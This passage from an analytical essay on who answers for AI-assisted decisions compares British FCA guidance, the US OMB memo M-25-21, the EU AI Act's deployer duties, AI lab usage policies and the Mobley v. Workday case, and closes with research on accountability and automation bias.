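
An agency that accepts a provider's claim about its error rate is in a similar position. The case also suggests that naming a manager does not excuse the organisation, because TSB paid its own fine, nearly 600 times as large as Abarca's, and compensated customers. It is less reassuring about who gets named, since Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined, although the decision to go ahead with the move was not his alone.

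### New British guidance on AI

In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year, including what it expects of senior managers. The FCA has since published a good deal but has not changed the regime.

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (July 2026) looked at how AI could change the industry by 2030. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent wanted to change how the regime assigns accountability. The review agreed that the regime works where AI operates in "Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes", in which a person directs the AI, works alongside it or advises it as it goes.

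The law firm TLT explains that the review was less confident about more autonomous AI because its workings are harder to see. The review's doubts begin with the "approver" mode, where the AI does the work and a person only approves certain steps. The benefits agency's caseworker is in roughly this position, so adding an approval doesn't remove the difficulty.

In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. They cover vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep operating when something fails, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The examples aren't binding, but the law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted they would influence what supervisors ask. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA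 has detected failings at more than 200 firms and may start to punish them.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). His complaint matters because a test of reasonable steps is fair only if managers can tell beforehand what counts as reasonable. But a detailed list would encourage managers to complete it and stop thinking.

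The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November and covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Firms and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when the firm uses AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

The regime has no separate senior manager for AI, and Skadden's summary doesn't list one among the review's recommendations. This is probably wise, because a "head of AI" at a lender would get the blame for bad loans even though the head of lending still decided who could borrow.

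### The whole process before the single output

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports a warning that human oversight of individual outputs is inadequate for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and that firms should instead make somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before they had the technology. The article attributes this view to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, although another version names the securities regulators' organisation IOSCO instead of the FSB.

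Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms have told the Bank of England their usual controls are under strain as AI moves into their core work.

The benefits agency example shows why the regulators may be right. The caseworker sees one refusal and one late payslip. Only someone who looks at the month's refusals together would notice that most people with a late payslip win their appeals, and only someone with authority over the model, the threshold and the staffing could act on it. That person can also decide that some outputs need no review and others need an hour.

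Individual review can still be useful. In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms, including human oversight, accountability frameworks and board oversight (Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026)). It had issued its report on them by November, according to Hodge's *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (2026). An executive who is accountable for the whole process will usually need reviewers within it, and will have a reason to check whether they catch errors.

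### American agencies under M-25-21

Vought's memorandum places duties on federal agencies and lets each agency's head delegate "accountability for risk acceptance" to officials lower down, so that the agency can act quickly. For high-impact AI, an agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely impact, with an independent review inside the agency
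- monitor it in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a way for the system to fail safely
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- consult users and the public

The practices cover more of the seven choices than a rule about human approval would. An agency must stop using a system if it can't properly reduce the system's risks, so somebody has to be responsible for that decision.

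Each agency also has a Chief AI Officer, who can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's essential work, and must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issued the memorandum. Some waivers will be sensible, because delaying a flood-warning system for a long public consultation, for example, could lead to deaths. The memorandum also tells the officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, so the person who decides whether to waive a safeguard has the job of promoting the technology. It would be better if an official who gains nothing from a launch decided on waivers.

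Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place and document them. Outsiders can judge compliance mainly from the AI use inventories and compliance plans that the agencies themselves publish. An inventory can show that an agency tested a system, but readers need the results to judge whether the test was any good. An agency can also avoid the practices by finding that a system is not high-impact, so a short list of high-impact systems may mean either that the agency's systems pose little risk or that it classified them too leniently.

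Claimants have little power to check whether an agency follows the memorandum. It states that it creates no rights for the public, so they can't sue an agency just for ignoring it, though other laws may help them. Agencies therefore answer for these practices mostly to OMB, whose stated aim is to speed up the use of AI.

### Deployers under the AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act puts its duties on the deployer as an organisation. From December 2027, the benefits agency would have to use its model according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. Where it controls the input data, it would have to make sure the data is relevant and representative enough. It would also have to tell claimants that it uses the model to make or assist decisions about them.

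If the agency has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider that learned about the holiday pay mistake from one customer could then correct the model for all its customers.

The agency must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short. Under Robodebt, the government asked people about income from several years earlier, and a claimant who discovers a mistake after a year could find the evidence gone. An agency that wants to be able to explain its decisions should keep the logs for at least as long as anyone can appeal or sue.

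Under Article 86, if a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects the warehouse worker, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a caseworker approved it. The GDPR doesn't give her this right if a caseworker really decided her claim.

Unlike the British regime, the Act does not require a deployer to name a senior executive. It does require overseers, but they will often be fairly junior, so an agency could comply by training its caseworkers well and still leave nobody in particular answerable for the threshold. Companies that break Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so the benefits agency might face no fine.

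| Arrangement | Who answers | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Teams and, in PwC's version, a use case owner | Their own organisation | Whatever the organisation decides |
| Senior Managers regime | The firm and a named executive | The FCA and the PRA | Fines, and bans from senior jobs |
| M-25-21 | The agency and the officials who accept the risk | OMB | The agency has to stop using the system |
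| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | National authorities | Fines, though perhaps not for public bodies |

### Duties passed on by contract

The agency's provider may have built its product on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sets conditions on the model's use. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance before they reach the consumer. It also makes the customer responsible for the accuracy of that advice or those decisions.

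This is reasonable because OpenAI can't know what a claimant's April payslip was for, and the agency can find out. But the policies don't state how long a review should take or how many errors it should catch, and the laboratory can rarely see whether one took place. Doctors who sign denials in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did, might count as qualified professionals. The laboratory can cut off a customer who breaks the rule, but it would lose that customer's money. The claimant usually can't enforce the contract because they are not a party to it.

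A contract can settle who ultimately pays. If the agency pays a claimant £380 because the provider misreported an error rate, a good contract lets it recover the money. IMDA recommends agreeing in advance on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and asking the provider to disclose what an agent can do and supply records of its actions. If the contract leaves gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether to use the agent. A small agency may have no power to negotiate with a large provider, in which case its only real option is not to use the agent.

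A contract between the agency and its provider does not change what either owes the claimant. In the Air Canada case, the customer didn't have to know who had supplied the chatbot.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that many American employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

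Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed part of the case to continue. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated rejecting candidates, which they used to do themselves, to Workday. Lin distinguished Workday's role from that of a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't alleged that it found jobs for people.

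So a vendor probably won't be treated as taking part in the decision if its product only applies the customer's rules. Its case is much weaker if the product uses its own standards to recommend some people and screen out others. The CJEU reached a similar result on SCHUFA's credit scores under a different law. In both cases the court looked at what the software did, and the vendor's statement that the customer decides was not enough.

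In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join his claim of age discrimination. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Workday objected that its customers used the software in different ways, but Lin thought the applicants shared a central question of whether the software's recommendations disadvantaged older people.

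That number is also a reason to hold vendors accountable. An employer that rejects 200 people may never notice that older applicants do slightly worse. A vendor with data from thousands of employers could detect a very small difference, and may be the only party able to do so.

These rulings only allowed the claims to go forward and did not find that Workday had discriminated. They also concern discrimination law, so the benefits agency's provider could not be sued on this theory for misreading holiday pay unless the mistake disproportionately harmed a protected group. The ruling on agents doesn't release the employers, who can still be liable for what their agents do.

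### Scapegoats, shared blame and paperwork

A named owner can become a scapegoat. The moral crumple zone is usually the person operating the system, but an organisation could just as easily blame a middle manager with an impressive title. Before accepting the job, the owner should ask whether she can refuse a launch, get the test results, spend money on reviewers and stop the system. If she can't, naming her as the owner protects her superiors. Britain's regulators reduce this danger by approving senior managers and by punishing the firm as well, though Abarca's case shows they may still end up with only one person to fine.

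Shared responsibility has the opposite problem, because each owner can blame the others. Giving each choice one owner helps, but the threshold and staffing example shows that two reasonable choices made separately can together cause harm. The executive who manages both owners has to answer for the combination. She can't claim that she left it to her staff, since coordinating them is her job.

Written records can satisfy an auditor even if nobody thought about the claimants. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and found that accountability makes people think harder only under particular conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and they need to be unaware of what answer their audience wants. The audience needs to be well informed and to care about accuracy and about how people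 reached the decision. People who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it.

If the head of benefit decisions fills in a form after choosing 5%, she will therefore probably use it to defend 5%. It would be more useful to have her write down beforehand what she expects, for example that caseworkers will catch 60% of planted errors, and to tell her that an audit office will compare this with the result. She would also find it harder to complete the record without thinking if it had to include a colleague's objection and her reply.

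### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

The most direct evidence comes from studies of people who use automation. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from following or relying on the aid. In an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable had no such benefit. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful.

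This gives some support for holding the caseworker accountable for accuracy, provided she has the file and enough time. It is weak evidence on whether naming an executive reduces wrongful refusals.

The evidence for the Senior Managers regime is that regulators have used it, as they did against Abarca, and that nearly all the firms the PRA surveyed for its 2020 evaluation said it had improved behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so, and the survey was not about AI. Still, no other arrangement here has been in force for as long with penalties for named executives.

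In at least one case, a rule that relies on organisations to publish their own records has produced few of them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The inventories under M-25-21 depend on a similar judgement by each agency.

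Singapore's division of roles and the FSB's practices are recommendations. IMDA's examples describe what companies do without comparing their error rates with anyone else's. Article 26 can't have reduced errors in benefit decisions, because its duties haven't started. The laboratories' policies give no figures on how often customers carry out the reviews they promise. *Mobley* has given vendors a reason to test their products for discrimination, but that doesn't show that the products discriminate less. No one has tested any of these arrangements in the way that Green's institutional oversight would require.
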